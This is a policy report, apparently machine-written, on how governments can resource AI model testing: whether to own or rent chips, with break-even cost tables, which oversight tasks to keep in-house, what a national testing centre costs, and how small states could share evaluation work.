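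AISI needs some such guarantee because many others want the same chips. Sovereign AI, a government-backed investment fund, reports in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that start-ups applied for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months. Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million a year, with every chip running nonstop. The fund then doubled the computing available to the start-ups it supports, but Isambard-AI had not grown. A minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament in April gave the same number of chips as at its launch. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that a government-commissioned evaluation called the first phase of the AI Research Resource a success but found signs that demand was starting to exceed capacity.

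The UK government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, partly by renting computing capacity. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a planned contract, worth up to £250 million including VAT, for one firm to obtain cloud computing from several providers. In an earlier notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, officials had planned to reserve a core amount of capacity and rent more when needed.

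The United States and the European Union have larger public machines. The US Energy Department's national laboratories own several, including El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, which runs classified work on nuclear weapons. A state can therefore do secret work on its own supercomputer. But the US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, so it would have to arrange access with the Energy Department. In Europe, the EuroHPC partnership funds supercomputers shared by researchers and businesses in its member countries, which include Britain. Sharing gives a small country some time on machines it could not afford alone, but a machine with many outside users is poorly suited to secret tests.

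### When owning is cheaper

A government that owns a chip pays for it even when it is idle. If it rents on demand, it pays by the hour and can stop at any time. If it reserves a chip, it commits to paying for a fixed period, usually at a lower hourly price, whether or not it uses the chip.

Owning is cheaper than renting on demand if the chip is busy for more than this share of the year:

break-even use = yearly cost of an owned chip ÷ (8,760 hours × hourly rental price)

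Spheron, a company that rents out chips, puts the purchase price of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, at $25,000 to $35,000 (*NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026*, 2026). If a government pays $30,000 for the chip and $10,000 for its share of a server and network, and uses them for four years, the hardware costs $10,000 a year. Electricity might add $1,300 (one kilowatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour), and the building, repairs and staff another $2,700, for a total of $14,000 a year. Renting a chip for a full year at $2.50 an hour would cost $21,900, so owning is cheaper if the government uses the chip more than about 64% of the time.

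Prices in late 2026 are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for November, which lowers the break-even to 41%. The break-even varies widely with the provider's price and the chip's useful life. In the table, a two-year life raises the yearly cost of owning to $24,000.

| Hourly price of an H100 | Break-even, four-year life | Break-even, two-year life |
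|---|---|---|
| $1.79 (the provider Lium) | 89% | Owning never pays |
| $2.50 (illustration) | 64% | Owning never pays |
| $3.92 (November median) | 41% | 70% |
| $12.29 (top of Spheron's range) | 13% | 22% |

The break-even is similar at Isambard-AI's actual price. The machine cost about $300 million, or $55,000 per chip, including everything around the chips. With a four-year life and the same running costs as above, that comes to about $17,800 per chip a year, and the break-even at the November median is 52%. Isambard-AI's chips are of the same generation as the H100.

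Reserving an H100 costs a median of $3.26 an hour, or about $28,600 a year. The government pays that regardless of how much it uses the chip, so in this example owning is cheaper than reserving at any level of use. Reserving is cheaper than renting on demand only if the chip is in use more than 83% of the time. For the newer B300, which costs $5.02 an hour reserved and $9.32 on demand, the threshold is 54%. Sarı warns that these medians come from different sets of providers, so a buyer would need to compare quotes for the same machine.

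A testing team may not use its chips enough to justify owning them. If it tests five open-weight models a year for three weeks each, it uses them 29% of the time. Researchers could use the idle time, as they do on Isambard-AI. But a government has most reason to own an isolated machine, and that is the hardest kind to keep in use because lending it to outsiders would weaken its security.

The extra cost is modest for a small machine. Owning 64 chips costs $896,000 a year, at $14,000 each, while renting them on demand for those 15 weeks would cost about $632,000. The government would pay about $264,000 a year more for secrecy, plus the cost of guarding the room.

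### Ageing chips, shortages and sudden demand

Supercomputers age quickly. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world between November 2025 and November 2026, while Dawn, an older machine at Cambridge, fell from 92nd to 117th. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a Cambridge machine called Zenith in place of Dawn. A machine that has dropped in rank can still run tests, but it may have trouble running models designed for newer chips. A government that rents can switch to newer chips without replacing its own hardware.

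Recent shortages have favoured owners, however, because a government that already owned its chips would have avoided the rise in rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as AI companies rushed to find capacity. Sarı found that the median hourly price for a group of chips mostly from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the price for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Sarı's figures are only a rough guide because the mix of providers and chips changed over that period.

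Governments that rent chips may also find none available. In early November 2026, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings, though many of the others had unknown status. Shortages could come around major model releases, when governments most need to test. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that rental prices for Nvidia's B200 rose by 114% in six weeks in spring 2026, and that earlier jumps had come around major releases, though this doesn't prove that the releases caused them.

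A government can't build a supercomputer quickly enough to respond to a surge. Britain planned to open its next one, in Edinburgh, in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the centre that will run it, now expects service to begin in early 2028. SemiAnalysis found that the rush for AI chips had also raised memory prices, so new machines may cost more than planned. A government could own or reserve enough chips for its regular work and secure in advance the right to rent more at a set price. Without that right, it would have to compete with AI companies for chips whenever a new model came out.

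### Renting from a company with a stake in the result

The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build their own AI models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A government that rents computers from one of them could therefore end up testing a model made by its provider or by a company its provider has invested in.

Even without reading the test questions, the provider could tell from how much computing a government uses, and when, that it is preparing a test or investigating an incident. The provider could also raise its prices or enforce a rule against hacking experiments just as the government was about to publish an unwelcome result. There is no evidence that any provider has done this to a government tester, but a government should not have to rely on the goodwill of a company it oversees.

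Foreign governments also worry about losing access to American AI, as happened briefly with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Olson describes Britain's investment in computing partly as insurance against this. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer could not have restored access to those models, but Britain could still use it to run open-weight models and its own research if the US government ever told American cloud providers to stop serving foreign testers.

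Britain's planned cloud contract offers some protection because it calls for several providers. However, DSIT would let the firm in charge use its own cloud too, which could give it a reason to favour itself. The firm could also become hard to replace, like the suppliers in HMRC's Aspire contract. DSIT could require the firm to disclose any investments in AI companies, and could regularly move a test from one provider to another to check that the test still works.

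Buying chips doesn't end dependence on AI investors either, because Nvidia, which made the chips in Isambard-AI, has also invested in AI companies. But a supplier has much less influence over a machine once the government has it. A sensible arrangement for most governments would be to pay for access to closed models, rent chips for most open-weight tests, share a public supercomputer for research and own a small isolated machine for secret work. If a cloud provider cut the government off, the isolated machine could take over the most urgent open-weight tests.

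## Which tasks to keep in-house, and how many people they take

Governments can rent computers more easily than they can outsource judgement. Most will split the work of oversight between their own staff and outsiders, so they need a way to decide which tasks to keep in-house and an estimate of how many people those tasks require.

### The Oxford sorting scheme

In their Oxford memo of January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues propose a method for one part of the work, developing new tests, and compare four approaches. A public body can write a test itself, write it jointly with contractors, fund third parties to write it independently, or leave it to the AI company, under a voluntary promise or a legal duty. AI companies have the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but they gain from an easy test.

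The memo mentions nine criteria for choosing between these approaches but lists only eight in its body. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgently the government needs the test, and whether the developer has good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it requires, and how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

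The government then rules out any candidate who lacks the skills, clearances, access or money to write the test. Among those left, it looks for the quickest one who is independent enough, given what is at stake. If a capable developer has a conflict of interest, the government also has to consider whether it would notice that the test didn't work, and how soon.

Different groups may develop different tests for the same danger. The memo proposes keeping tests in government if they draw on classified knowledge of biological weapons, but funding several outside groups for trials of whether a model helps people use unclassified biology. It predicts that these trials will be fairly cheap because they don't need long technical development, though RAND's cyber trial took months, which is a reason to doubt this.

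Under the scheme, verifiability depends mostly on the test itself, for example on how well its developer documented it. But verifiability also depends on the verifier's expertise. The scheme doesn't account for how the government's own skills would change if outsiders wrote every test.

### Scale AI's case for outside evaluators

Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry test with CAISSI, wants governments to buy much more testing from outside evaluators. Its *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that these evaluators become "the backbone" of the system, writing and running the tests and delivering the findings. Government agencies would choose which dangers to test for, interpret the results and warn the people who need to prepare. AI companies would provide early access under agreements. Scale says this could start immediately, without a new law or agency.

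Scale is right that agencies have knowledge no outside evaluator can replace, for example about pathogens or offensive cyber operations. It also makes sense to commission tests before a crisis. But Scale would leave interpreting the results to officials who might never have run a test, and they would struggle to tell whether a good result meant that the model was safe or that the test was weak.

Scale would profit from its proposal, and the post ends by offering to match the reader's project with Scale's experts. Two weeks before the post, the company won a $500 million Pentagon contract for data analysis and decision support, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Meta, which owns part of Scale, has also been its customer since 2019. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s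 Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no preferential access to anything.

Meta also illustrates a weakness of voluntary agreements. In June 2026 it was the only major American developer still resisting federal review of its models (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Scale's proposal would have left the government unable to test Meta's models before release, though there is no evidence that Scale had anything to do with Meta's resistance.

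*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more generally for mostly private auditing under government oversight. Its reasons are that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with new models, and that private auditors prevent any one institution from having too much power over AI oversight. The AI Office's slow recruitment supports the first, and the White House's treatment of CAISI supports the second. A state should therefore want capable testers outside government as well as its own.

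### Six questions to ask of each task

Incomplete-contract theory and the cases of lost expertise suggest six questions:

- Can the state specify good work and verify that it received it?
- How much harm would hidden skimping do?
- How much does the task depend on new ideas?
- Are there rival suppliers?
- Does the work need secret knowledge?
- How fast would the state's own skill decay if it stopped doing the work?

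The answers should not be added up into a score. A state can usually buy work that it can verify, even if skimping would be harmful, because it would catch the skimping. If skimping would be harmful and the state can't verify the work, it should do the work itself. A need for secret knowledge is nearly enough on its own to justify keeping a task in-house. A need for new ideas favours outside suppliers, but only if the state can recognise a good idea and pay for it. A small number of suppliers increases the risk of hold-up. If the state's skill would decay quickly, it should keep doing at least some of the work.

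| Task | Verifiable? | Harm from skimping | New ideas needed | Rival suppliers | Secrets | Skill decay | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Poorly | High | Some | Few | Often | Slow | State, with outside advice |
| Building tests | Partly | High | Many | Several | Sometimes | Fast | Mostly suppliers, some by the state |
| Routine testing | Mostly | Moderate | Few | Several | Rarely | Fast | Mostly suppliers, a sample by the state |
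| Classified testing | Partly | High | Many | Very few | Always | Fast | State |
| Re-checking | Poorly | High | Some | Few | Sometimes | Fast | State |
| Investigating incidents | Poorly | High | Many | Few | Often | Fast | State, with specialists on call |
| Final judgement | Poorly | High | Few | None | Often | Slow | State only |

These ratings are judgements, and a country with more suppliers or fewer experts might reach different ones.

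### The contested placements

Almost everyone leaves the final judgement to the state. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) treat an outside evaluator's findings as "evidence, not verdicts", for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to use in making their own decisions. Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks need testing.

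A stricter proposal is that the people who set the rules should never apply them. This would stop a testing body from choosing thresholds that suit its existing tests. But the plan needs several new institutions, including a fund administrator and bodies to certify evaluators, and a threshold written without testers' input may be impossible to test. A simpler arrangement is for testers to advise on the threshold and for a minister or regulator to set it and publish the reasons.

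Building tests is the hardest task to assign to either in-house staff or contractors, because unnoticed corner-cutting is very harmful but new ideas are very valuable. Even the US centre has sought a contractor to help build tests of how well models can do AI research, according to OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought*.

A state could buy most of its tests from competing suppliers and write a few of its own in each area of danger. Writing tests would teach its staff what a good one takes, and they could use their own tests to check the bought ones. For example, if a model did well on the state's cyber test and badly on the supplier's, staff would have a reason to examine both tests.

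Routine testing is better suited to outsourcing, because a contract can specify most of it. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators in stages and accepting the work only if qualified people followed a plan approved in advance. Payment would not depend on a favourable result or increase with the number of failures found. The state should still run some routine tests itself to keep its staff in practice.

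Repeating the same test can reveal carelessness or invented results, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. Re-checking with a different method can reveal that the original test was weak. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments of this kind, in which the assessor chooses how to examine a developer's safety claims.

A rival firm could do both. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of an industry-funded pool for such work and prevent the companies and the original evaluator from vetoing it. But in a small market, firms may hesitate to embarrass each other, and when two of them disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. The state should therefore keep the final check in-house, even if it sometimes hires a second firm.

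Incidents are too irregular for a government to permanently employ everyone it might need. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts whom a public body can call on quickly through agreements signed in advance. A small permanent team could secure the records and decide what to ask for, then bring in specialists to help read the transcripts.

### Costing a full American centre

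IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what a national testing centre would cost, based on two versions of the US centre. A limited version would cost $26 million a year and would run basic tests and write baseline standards. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million a year, more than five times the centre's 2026 budget, and would carry out all of the centre's tasks in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

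The estimate starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal costs, which gives about $350,000 per post. It then divides the full centre's work into four workstreams. If the workstreams' costs are all for staff, they imply the following headcount.

| Workstream | Yearly cost | Implied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m | 10 |
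| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2m | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0m** | **149** |

(The posts add up to 148 because of rounding.)

IFP adds one support post for every six to ten technical posts. These 15 to 25 extra people bring staff costs to between $57 million and $61 million. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, followed by 10% of the new total for contracting and 8% of it for compute. The result is between $74 million and $79 million, somewhat less than IFP's "up to $84M". Reaching $84 million would take about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical staff.

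These percentages give a simple formula for the full cost of a post:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000

At that rate, $84 million pays for 185 people and $26 million for 57, about 50 of them technical.

### What changes the headcount

The 8% for compute is only $5.7 million in the full version. That share may need to be higher, because longer test runs can reveal much more ability. The table shows how many people each budget would pay for if IFP's assumptions changed.

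| Assumptions | Posts for $26m | Posts for $84m |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's own | 57 | 185 |
| Compute at 30% instead of 8% | 48 | 156 |
| Contracting at 30% instead of 10% | 49 | 158 |
| $500,000 per post instead of $350,000 | 40 | 129 |
| Compute at 30% and $500,000 per post | 34 | 109 |

If compute rises to 30%, the full centre must either cut 29 posts or add about $16 million to its budget. Higher pay has a larger effect. IFP acknowledges that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, so a centre that needed many senior people would cost more.

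IFP's plan also makes a less obvious assumption, that tests can run for "many years" before they need major updates. It expects engineers to build the tests first and then move on to other work, such as running them. AISI's experience contradicts this, since new models soon made its tests too easy. If IFP's plan depended on moving 35 of the 70 people who develop tests, and those 35 had to keep developing tests instead, the centre would need 35 more people, at a full cost of about $16 million a year.

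Some of IFP's 149 technical posts are for work other than oversight, such as promoting American standards abroad and running hackathons to find talent. Developing and running evaluations takes 109 of the posts, close to the 100 or more technical staff at AISI. This similarity is weak evidence that IFP's estimate is right, because IFP used AISI's staffing to check its estimates. IFP also expects other agencies to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so the government as a whole would need more people than the centre employs.

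A large state that contracted out two-thirds of its test-building and half of its routine testing would need to keep about 43 of those 109 posts in-house. IFP doesn't list any posts specifically for re-checking contractors' work or investigating incidents, so 50 to 60 technical staff would be a safer minimum. Most of the other posts would become contractors' jobs, which the state would still have to pay for.

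Stein and colleagues' estimates for individual tasks offer a rough check. They thought that judging all the test evidence on one new model could take three to 20 people working for a month. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies each release a model about every two months. At that rate, four companies would release 24 models a year, and judging the evidence on all of them would take six to 40 full-time people. Each of four kinds of in-depth testing, including expert red-teaming, could take another ten to 100 people for a month per model. Doing all four on all 24 models would take 80 to 800 full-time people.

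Those ranges are very wide and date from early 2024. AI agents can now do some of the work, as they did for METR, though people have to catch their mistakes. The estimates still suggest that 50 to 60 people could supervise a testing system for a large state but could not do all the testing themselves.

### Why a share of the budget is a poor guide

IFP also claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure is hard to reproduce. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of Britain's roughly £1.3 trillion in annual public spending. The same share of the roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $355 million.

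The $850 million figure implies a British budget of only about £540 billion, which is closer to what government departments spend on day-to-day services, excluding state pensions, most benefits and debt interest. If IFP used a figure like that, it should have excluded the equivalent American spending too, which would have made the result far lower than $850 million.

Even a correct calculation would be a poor guide to how many testers a country needs. A cyber test of a given model costs about the same in London as in Washington, and a country that spends more on pensions doesn't have more models to test. At IFP's cost per post, $850 million would pay for almost 1,900 people, ten times as many as in IFP's full version. At the other extreme, a country with a budget of €20 billion would spend €1 million, enough to hire two or three people.

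Scaling staff by the size of the industry has a similar problem. Stein and colleagues adjusted the staff of other American regulators to match an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. Under this method, the staff of 40 who oversee cybersecurity at nuclear plants becomes 1,250 to 2,000, while an aviation staff of about 1,800 becomes 600 to 900. If AI companies doubled their revenue by selling the same models to more customers, the method would double the number of testers. Counting the models, tests and companies to inspect is more useful.

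### What small states need

A country with a few million people can't employ a specialist for every danger, but it can share the work. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier AI companies could develop and run the most critical tests for other countries' institutes. An international network of public testing institutes has already tried joint testing three times.

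*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten member institutes did. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya's role grew from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or lacked the means to do more.

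Under this division of work, a small state that relies on shared results could get its least reliable scores in the language its own people use. In the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute taking part, and Kenya didn't control the scoring.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives shared guidance on automated evaluations, in which another AI model often grades the answers. These evaluations take little work to repeat on many models, so they suit a small team. But someone who speaks the language of the answers still has to read a sample and check the grades.

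Computing power need not be the main obstacle. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of chip time for one speech recognition study, which would cost less than $100 at the median H100 price in November 2026. A long cyber test of a frontier model would cost more, but a small state could run a few. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

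A small state could start with about six people. Two would run tests, so that the state keeps the skill if one of them leaves. A cybersecurity specialist and a biologist could assess results in their fields, perhaps while working part-time for other agencies. The fifth would test models in the country's own languages, and the sixth would negotiate access and pass warnings to hospitals, banks and power companies. This is an estimate based on the tasks involved, but it falls within Stein and colleagues' range of one to seven full-time people to judge the evidence on four important models a year.

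Six people would cost about $2.7 million a year at IFP's cost per post, and less where salaries are lower. Ten countries could instead share a centre like IFP's limited version, with about 50 technical staff, for $2.6 million each. Each country would still need two or three people at home to interpret the centre's results and explain them to ministers.

Sharing also leaves a small state dependent on whoever runs the tests. If the lead institute loses access to a model, as AISI did in September 2026, every country that relies on the institute's results loses them too. A mistake in a shared test could mislead all of them. To guard against these risks, a small state could reproduce one shared result each year and sign its own access agreements where companies will accept them.

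Few countries outside the United States and the EU can compel a company to submit to testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment, while only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. It concludes that these governments are building the capacity to evaluate AI faster than they are requiring companies to undergo evaluation.

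Testers are also of little use if nobody can respond to what they find. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) draws on AI assessments in poorer countries and argues that weak institutions are a bigger constraint than technology. Its example is a system that predicts landslides, which saves lives only if the state can warn the village and rescue people there. A government with money for only one more post might therefore do better to hire someone to help hospitals fix their software after a cyber warning than to hire a seventh AI specialist.
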